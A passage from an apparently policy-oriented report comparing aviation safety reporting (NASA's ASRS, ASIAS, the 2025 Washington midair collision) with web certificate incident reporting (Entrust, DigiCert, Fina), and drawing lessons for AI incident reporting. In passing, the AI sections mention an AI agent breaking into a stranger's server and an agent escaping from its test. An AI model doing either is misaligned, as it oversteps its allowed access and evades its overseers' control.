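5. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.
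6. The finished record goes into a public database.

Analysts do not investigate whether a report is true. Reynard explains that the programme's mandate forbids them to check it with other people, and that they lack the resources to do so. An alert is therefore only an allegation, which the recipient has to investigate.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert either, but many recipients do. When Billings reported, recipients had replied to 108 of the 130 alerts issued in the program's first quarter, and action was under way on 70. In a more recent case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. The marking already met the official standard, so an inspector checking only for compliance would have had no reason to request a change.

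NASA also publishes lessons in a free monthly newsletter, typically read more than 1.5 million times a year, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). A pilot at any airline can read about another airline's near miss, which TWA's crew could not do in 1974.

The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, gives an expected intake of 126,000 reports a year and a contract cost of about $3 million, or roughly $24 per report. Airlines forward 85% of the system's reports from their own internal programmes, so the system depends heavily on companies collecting reports first and agreeing to share them.

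### What the pilot gains

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" means that the FAA cannot use the report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against the pilot. "Transactional immunity" means that the FAA waives the penalty for the event itself, even if it learns of the event from another source, such as radar. The pilot gets this waiver only if:

- the violation was inadvertent
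- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The FAA narrowed this waiver of penalties in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist at all, and Reynard believes that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended the programme. He also thinks a reporting system might succeed without waiving penalties, but not without use immunity.

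According to the FAA, nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management. That record probably matters as much as the rules' wording, because pilots have to decide whether to believe the rules.

### What the reports cannot measure, and who pays for them

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it also depends on how willing people are to report. In 2023 NASA received 106,087 reports, 62% more than in 2020. It regarded the increase as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But air travel had collapsed in 2020, and NASA received slightly more reports in 2019 than in 2023, so the increase may mostly reflect the return of normal traffic.

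The system also depends on the FAA, the regulator from which NASA keeps reporters' names, to pay for its operations. NASA provides some support in kind. In 2005 trade groups helped to prevent a funding cut that could have stopped the programme, according to AIN's *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* (2006). An older article by InvestigateWest reported that funding had been flat since 1997 and that staff fully processed only 20% of reports.

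This dependence is awkward because the FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so it pays for alerts about problems in its own work. Eight of the 36 alerts in February 2026 concerned air traffic control equipment or procedures.

### Pooling flight data

Pilots can only report what they notice. A second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), collects data whether or not anyone files a report. The FAA and the industry launched it in October 2007 with seven airlines, and more than 220 operators have now joined, according to ASIAS. They contribute flight recordings and employee reports, which analysts combine with radar tracks, weather records and other data.

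MITRE, the nonprofit that also operates the CVE catalogue, runs ASIAS as a trusted third party with funding from the FAA. NBAA, which represents business aviation, says the programme removes identities from the data before combining them. An airline can compare its record with an anonymous industry average but cannot look up a competitor's.

Confidentiality agreements also limit what the FAA's own inspectors may use when they oversee airlines. The Washington Times (2013) reported that an FAA official defended this secrecy as necessary to get airlines to share information. The argument is plausible, since airlines join voluntarily. But in 2020, when ASIAS covered 99% of American airline operations, inspectors still had no access to national trends from the confidential data. An inspector could miss a problem at one airline that ASIAS had already found at several others.

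ASIAS has contributed to specific improvements. In 2022, for example, its analysis helped justify a new approach path at Denver that reduced the risk of collisions between aircraft landing on parallel runways. That ended a decade of work on the problem. Its contribution to the general safety of American airlines is harder to establish, because their fatal accident rate had already fallen by 83% in the decade before ASIAS began.

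### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, which passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the Potomac's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass as little as 75 feet below a landing jet, and closer if it flew farther west.

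The danger was visible in data that the FAA already held. KBIA (2025) reported the NTSB's count of 15,214 close encounters between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, set out the board's full analysis, which compares several sources:

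| Evidence of close encounters near the airport | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that pilots filed with their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an aeroplane | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 |
| Cockpit alarms telling a crew how to avoid another aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 |
| Helicopter and aeroplane within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |

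These figures give a rare but rough measure of how much voluntary reports cover. The pilots' reports amount to 0.4% of the encounters in the last row, but 27% of those within 500 feet on the two helicopter routes. The second figure is more relevant to safety, because many of the 390 encounters may not have alarmed anyone. It is still approximate, since the periods differ, some reports may concern encounters elsewhere, and other systems also received reports.

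Even so, the reports contained useful information that radar did not. Pilots and controllers described confusing communications and the strain of having one controller handle both helicopters and aeroplanes, and both problems contributed to the crash.

### Why nobody acted

The main failures were in triage, distribution and adoption rather than in coverage. More than one close call a month reached the reporting systems, and the FAA could have examined the radar data at any time.

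An FAA computer system selected 874 events near the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look for matching voluntary reports. But an encounter can be dangerous even when everyone follows the rules, particularly when the rules let pilots avoid other aircraft by sight at night.

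**Distribution.** Each organisation saw only part of the evidence:

| Organisation | What it could see | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic branch | Nearly every source | An analysis that recognised the risk |
| ASIAS | Encounter data and records of cockpit alarms | Active monitoring of either |
| PSA Airlines, which flew the jet | Its pilots' reports and some alarm data from ASIAS | The FAA's encounter data |
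| US Army | Public FAA data, which it did not routinely use | Membership of ASIAS and a programme to monitor its helicopters' flights |

Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners, and the FAA had no established process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures once it found out, which suggests that notifying other operators might have reduced the risk with little effort.

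After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a working group at the airport's control tower proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The group repeated the proposal in later years, but members recalled getting little explanation of why their superiors did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, partly because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

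The controllers had identified this stretch of the route years before the crash, so the FAA cannot be fully excused, even though warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight and thousands of encounters had ended safely. The FAA removed the stretch from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision and about 12 years after the near miss that had prompted the first proposal.

The crash also involved a hazard like the one Accascina had reported. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a microphone key and blocked most of the instruction. In 1994, the FAA had published a standard for equipment that prevents blocked transmissions, but only one manufacturer had ever obtained approval under it.

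The NTSB's summary of its findings, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's decisions first among the causes. The FAA had put the helicopter route too close to the runway approach and failed to review its routes and data regularly or act on recommendations. The other causes include excessive reliance on pilots' eyesight, the controllers' workload, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about errors in their altimeters. The NTSB lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

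The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved. It also called for an outside audit of how air traffic facilities share safety data. A public database would let airlines, the Army and researchers look for patterns the FAA had missed. Outside scrutiny matters because the FAA was judging evidence about its own air traffic service, and some former employees told investigators they had feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

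### Would the same bargain work for AI?

ASRS protects individuals, which limits its value as a precedent for AI companies that want legal protection for incident reports. A pilot who makes a mistake may die in the resulting crash, so pilots have a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of a fine. A company whose AI agent breaks into a stranger's server does not face the same danger. Fines and lawsuits do more to make companies careful than pilots, so waiving them for companies could do more harm.

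The conditions of the waiver would also exclude many of the AI incidents in dispute. Under the same rules, the Hugging Face breach would probably count as an accident or a possible crime, and the recipient would have to pass OpenAI's report to investigators with the company's name attached. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 would be more likely to qualify, because it came before anyone outside the company had been harmed. The five-year condition would also be hard to apply, because a company running thousands of agents could commit a second violation within days of the first.

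The waiver of penalties is valuable to pilots because radar can reveal their mistakes to the FAA. To use invented numbers, if the FAA has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake and would suspend the pilot for 60 days, filing a report saves the pilot an expected 30 days of suspension. If outsiders have only a 2% chance of discovering an AI company's failure, and the fine would be $1 million, the same waiver is worth $20,000 to the company. The company could easily decide that staying silent costs less than reporting, especially if the report might help someone sue it.

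Outside evidence would change that calculation, but a developer testing an unreleased model on its own machines often has the only logs. For those tests, a voluntary safe harbour would also need inspections or compulsory logs that an outsider can examine.

It is easier to apply use immunity to AI companies, because it resembles the narrow safe harbour that would shield a company's report but not its logs. Reynard judged this protection to be the essential one, which is encouraging, although he was writing about pilots.

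A closer equivalent of the pilot is the engineer who sees an agent escape from its test and worries about losing their job. NASA runs a similar reporting system for railways, under agreements between the railway companies and their regulator. It can protect workers who report from action by their employer as well as from official penalties. An AI version could let employees report near misses to an independent body without first persuading their managers that the event was serious. It would also need to protect their identities, since only a handful of people may have known about the test.

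AI companies could also copy ASIAS by giving a trusted third party anonymised records of agents' actions. Analysts might then find failures that no employee had noticed. This would be harder than pooling altitudes and speeds because of users' private data, and the Washington collision shows that pooled data may go unexamined.

An alert also has to reach someone with the power to act. NASA can write to an airport or the FAA, but alerts about most AI hazards have no obvious recipient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that a reporting system uncovers. These regulators could be required to reply to each alert by a fixed date and publish their reasons if they decline to act, a guarantee that the controllers who wanted to move Route 4 did not have.

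## Web certificates: public incident reports enforced by browser makers

Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, must report their failures publicly and under their own names, and their competitors read the reports. This differs from aviation, which encourages people to report by keeping their names secret.

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Each browser or device has a list of trusted authorities, called a root store. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (which makes Firefox) maintain the main root stores.

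Normally, any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website. Even if the bank chooses a careful authority, a careless one could still give a criminal a certificate in the bank's name. If the criminal can also intercept a customer's connection, the customer's browser will accept the fake site as genuine. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

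### Reports that anyone can question

Several root store operators jointly run the Common CA Database (CCADB), which sets the reporting rules. CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026) define an incident as any failure by a certificate authority to follow its own policies, the industry's rules or a root store's requirements, whether or not anyone was harmed. Certificate authorities therefore have to report many events that AI laws would leave out.

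1. Within 72 hours of learning of an incident, the authority posts at least a preliminary report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public issue tracker.
2. Within 14 days of that first disclosure, it posts a full report. This includes a timeline that starts before the failure, the root causes, a dated list of fixes and related incidents from at least the past two years, including those at other authorities.
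3. Anyone may ask questions, and the authority must respond within seven days.
4. The report stays open until the authority has completed its fixes and no questions remain.

Outsiders can file reports too, and participants may use accounts that do not identify them. Authorities can keep security-sensitive reports private until they have dealt with the danger, but must then publish them.

Certificate authorities must list related incidents in their reports, which makes them look at one another's failures. None of the AI reporting laws does this. The rules also apply to the reporting itself. In January 2026 the Chinese authority CFCA opened a new incident because it had filed an earlier full report 14 days late (songxinlei, *CFCA*). Mozilla (2024) counted 136 open incidents between 1 January and 20 May 2024. Many concerned small technical errors, and CCADB considers the quality of an authority's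 reports more important than their number.

### How public logs work

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers started, often lets outsiders find errors. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate.

Chrome checks these timestamps before it accepts a certificate. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days generally needs timestamps from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. At least two of the logs must have different operators. If an authority keeps a certificate out of the logs, Chrome rejects it. AI operators have no such incentive to publish incidents, because they can keep selling an agent without doing so.

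The logs use hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. Changing even one character of a certificate produces a different hash. A log with four certificates combines their hashes in pairs:

| Level | Hash | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | A, B, C, D | Certificates 1, 2, 3 and 4, one each |
| Pairs | AB, CD | A with B, and C with D |
| Root | ABCD | AB with CD |

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. The operator can then prove that certificate 3 is in the log by supplying only D and AB. A checker computes C from the certificate, combines it with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. Each additional hash doubles the number of certificates a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of a million certificates needs about 20 hashes.

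A similar check reveals whether the operator has changed earlier entries. Suppose the log held only certificates 1 and 2 yesterday, so its signed root was AB. Today the operator supplies CD, and anyone who kept yesterday's root can combine the two and check that the result equals today's root. If the operator had altered certificate 2 overnight, the new tree would contain a different AB and the check would fail. Laurie (2012), in *Certificate Transparency*, calls this a consistency proof.

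A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show each to different people. Laurie notes that each version would pass its own checks, so readers would have to compare roots to discover the deception. The system therefore depends on people keeping old roots and sharing them.

AI developers could use the same method without publishing their records. If a developer published a root for its test logs every day, an investigator could later detect whether anyone had altered or removed an entry. That would make it harder to delete unfavorable test runs before an audit, but it would not show that the developer had recorded every run.

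### Entrust and the pattern in its reports

In March 2024, Ryan Dickson of Chrome's root programme alerted Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, to a mistake. About 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. Entrust at first kept issuing such certificates and did not revoke the existing ones. It argued that the missing link had no effect on security and that replacing the certificates would harm its customers.

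Entrust eventually agreed to revoke the certificates. The rules allowed five days, but by 1 May it had revoked only 14,736, or 55%, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). The page lists 15 incidents from that spring and seven earlier ones. In a letter that May, Mozilla (2024) said that the recent incidents had started out relatively minor, but that Entrust's poor response had made them much worse.

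In 2020, after similar mistakes, Entrust had promised to plan for revoking certificates on time, recommend that customers automate certificate replacement, and follow other authorities' incidents. Other participants in Mozilla's public discussion compared the reports with these promises, found that Entrust had repeatedly broken them, and objected that it charged customers extra for automation. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024), published hours before Google announced its decision, described the company's problems since 2020.

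On 27 June 2024, Google said that Chrome would stop trusting certificates that Entrust issued after 31 October, a date it later moved to 11 November. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). Mozilla also decided to stop trusting new Entrust certificates, according to Cloudflare. In January 2025, the rival authority Sectigo took over Entrust's public certificate business (France, *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*, 2025).

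The case against Entrust came from comparing many incident reports, none of which would have justified this penalty alone. Outsiders could make the comparison because the reports were public. A regulator could have found the same pattern in confidential reports, but outsiders could not have checked its reasoning. Google penalised Entrust mainly for how it had handled its mistakes, so other certificate authorities still had good reason to report theirs. But the process was slow, with nearly four years between Entrust's promises and Google's decision.

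### DigiCert and the 24-hour deadline

A month later DigiCert, another large authority, discovered a more serious mistake. Customers can prove that they control a domain by putting a random code in its public records. In some cases the code must begin with an underscore, but since 2019 part of DigiCert's software had not always added one. Some websites let anyone create names under a shared domain but block names that start with an underscore. When the underscore was missing, a user of such a site might have obtained a certificate for a domain belonging to someone else.

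The rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. There were 83,267 of them, belonging to 6,807 customers. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, and his report on the original error give the following sequence:

| Date and time (UTC, 2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | GlobalSign, a rival authority, emails a DigiCert employee about the method |
| 3 July | A researcher asks DigiCert about missing underscores |
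| 28 July, 03:56 | DigiCert's engineers report the cause |
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert publishes a preliminary report |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert identifies the certificates and gives customers 24 hours to replace them |
| 30 July, 19:01 | A court forbids DigiCert to revoke certificates belonging to one customer, Alegeus |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow up to 120 hours for all customers |
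| 3 August, 19:30 | DigiCert has revoked all the website certificates |

Alegeus, a health industry company, argued that revocation would cut off access to healthcare accounts and that a seven-day delay would matter little. It also said that DigiCert had made the mistake and owed it valid certificates under their contract. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, notes that the court did not receive all the contract documents. The rules require customers to accept that an authority may revoke certificates immediately.

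The order, which DigiCert later said covered only one certificate, did not cause most of the delay. Customers running telecommunications, cloud and healthcare services had also told DigiCert they could not replace their certificates in time. Most customers still replaced certificates by hand, and some mistook DigiCert's warning for a scam. Chrome's representatives replied they could not grant exceptions and left the decision to DigiCert. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) suggests DigiCert would have been especially keen to avoid a reputation for slow revocation so soon after the Entrust decision.

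The start of the 24 hours was also disputed. DigiCert counted from when it had a list of the affected certificates, but one commenter argued that the period began when the authority learned of the problem. If the engineers' report on 28 July started the period, the deadline passed almost 19 hours before DigiCert warned its customers. California's and New York's AI reporting laws leave room for similar disputes.

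AI developers could face the same conflict if they had to withdraw a flawed model within a day, because their customers' services might stop working too. Reporting a flaw quickly is easier than withdrawing a model quickly. DigiCert published its first report within a day of finding the cause, though this was 25 days after the researcher first wrote to the company. It had spent much of that time asking for the serial number of a faulty certificate instead of checking its own code.

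### The price of candour

The full report candidly described DigiCert's internal failures. Jeremy Rowley, who had led the compliance team, wrote that "the ultimate root cause ended up being me" and announced his resignation. A later commenter objected that a company should not let one person take the blame for an organisational failure. CCADB's guidelines call for blameless analysis and let employees post from a company account, but public reports still protect individuals less than NASA's reporting system protects pilots.

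Public questioning can also lead to legal threats. In November 2024, DigiCert's lawyers told Sectigo to stop its chief compliance officer, Tim Callan, from making what they called misleading statements about the court order. Sectigo's general counsel, Holland, made the letter public in *DigiCert* in February 2025. DigiCert said that a competitor acting in bad faith could abuse the forum. After other participants, including Mozilla, objected, DigiCert said it regretted the letter, and it later promised not to threaten legal action over comments except in exceptional circumstances. One participant said the exception still made him hesitant to comment because he could not afford to defend himself.

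DigiCert's concern about competitors was reasonable, since rivals can win customers from an authority in trouble. DigiCert itself had produced webinar slides on Entrust's troubles (Rowley and Trzupek, 2024, *Entrust situation*). But competitors also have the expertise to spot a weak explanation, as GlobalSign's early question suggests. A moderator can publicly address an unfair comment, whereas a legal threat may deter fair questions that nobody else will think to ask. If AI companies published comparable reports, their critics would also need protection from such threats.

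### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that helps millions of devices find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for this address without permission. An attacker who had one of these certificates and controlled a user's connection could have impersonated the service.

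All 12 certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them. Someone raised the matter on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025, about 18 months after Fina issued the first one. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two direct reports through its programme for security researchers and misjudged both. Its staff saw a message on a public mailing list on 3 September and replied within 34 minutes. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning. Most of the delay was therefore in noticing the problem.

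Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it runs a log itself and alerts its own customers to suspicious certificates. But its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, and it had too many certificates for its staff to review by hand. It also had not turned on alerts for all its domains, because poor filtering produced too much noise. An operator that subscribes to dozens of AI governance feeds could have the same problem, unless the notices identify the affected models and tools precisely enough for software to pick out the relevant notices.

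Fina said the certificates were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Only some users of 1.1.1.1 were at risk, because Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did. Cloudflare was lucky that Fina had logged the certificates, because most programs that use such certificates to connect to 1.1.1.1 do not require logging.

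### Who decides which authorities to trust

Browser makers can enforce the rules because an authority's certificates are of little use if browsers reject them. This power is highly concentrated. Rowley and Trzupek put Chrome's market share at about 65%, so Google alone could make an authority useless to most websites by rejecting its certificates. Authorities and browser makers agree on many of the rules, but each browser maker decides which authorities to trust.

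Some browser makers also compete with the authorities they judge. Microsoft and Google each maintain a root store and run a public certificate authority. According to Sectigo's *Resource Library*, Callan, whose questions had prompted DigiCert's letter, has since joined Microsoft's certificate business. Google could gain from removing a competitor, although nothing in the Entrust case suggests that it acted for this reason. Mozilla took the same action against Entrust, and anyone can compare Google's reasons with the public reports.

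Google is also prominent among log operators. Chrome used to require a timestamp from at least one Google log. Removing this rule stopped Google's logs from being a single point of failure, at least in theory, according to Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement From CT Policy*. But in April 2026, a participant in the discussion of Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026) observed that most authorities still seemed to use a Google log. Having several root stores limits the damage from one maker's poor judgement, but only by protecting users of the other stores. For example, Microsoft trusted Fina, which put some Microsoft users at risk when Chrome users were safe.

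Even Google might hesitate to remove a very large authority, because thousands of organisations would have to replace their certificates. During the dispute over the lawyers' letter, one commenter asked whether DigiCert was "too big to fail". Google had reduced this problem with Entrust by continuing to trust certificates issued before the cut-off, so websites had until those certificates expired to find another supplier.

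No company has quite the same power over AI developers. Cloud providers that sell other companies' models could come closest, by refusing to add new models from developers that do not publish incident reports. Customers could keep using the older models while they looked for alternatives. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build their own models, so they would be judging competitors. A developer that sells directly to customers could also still operate without them.
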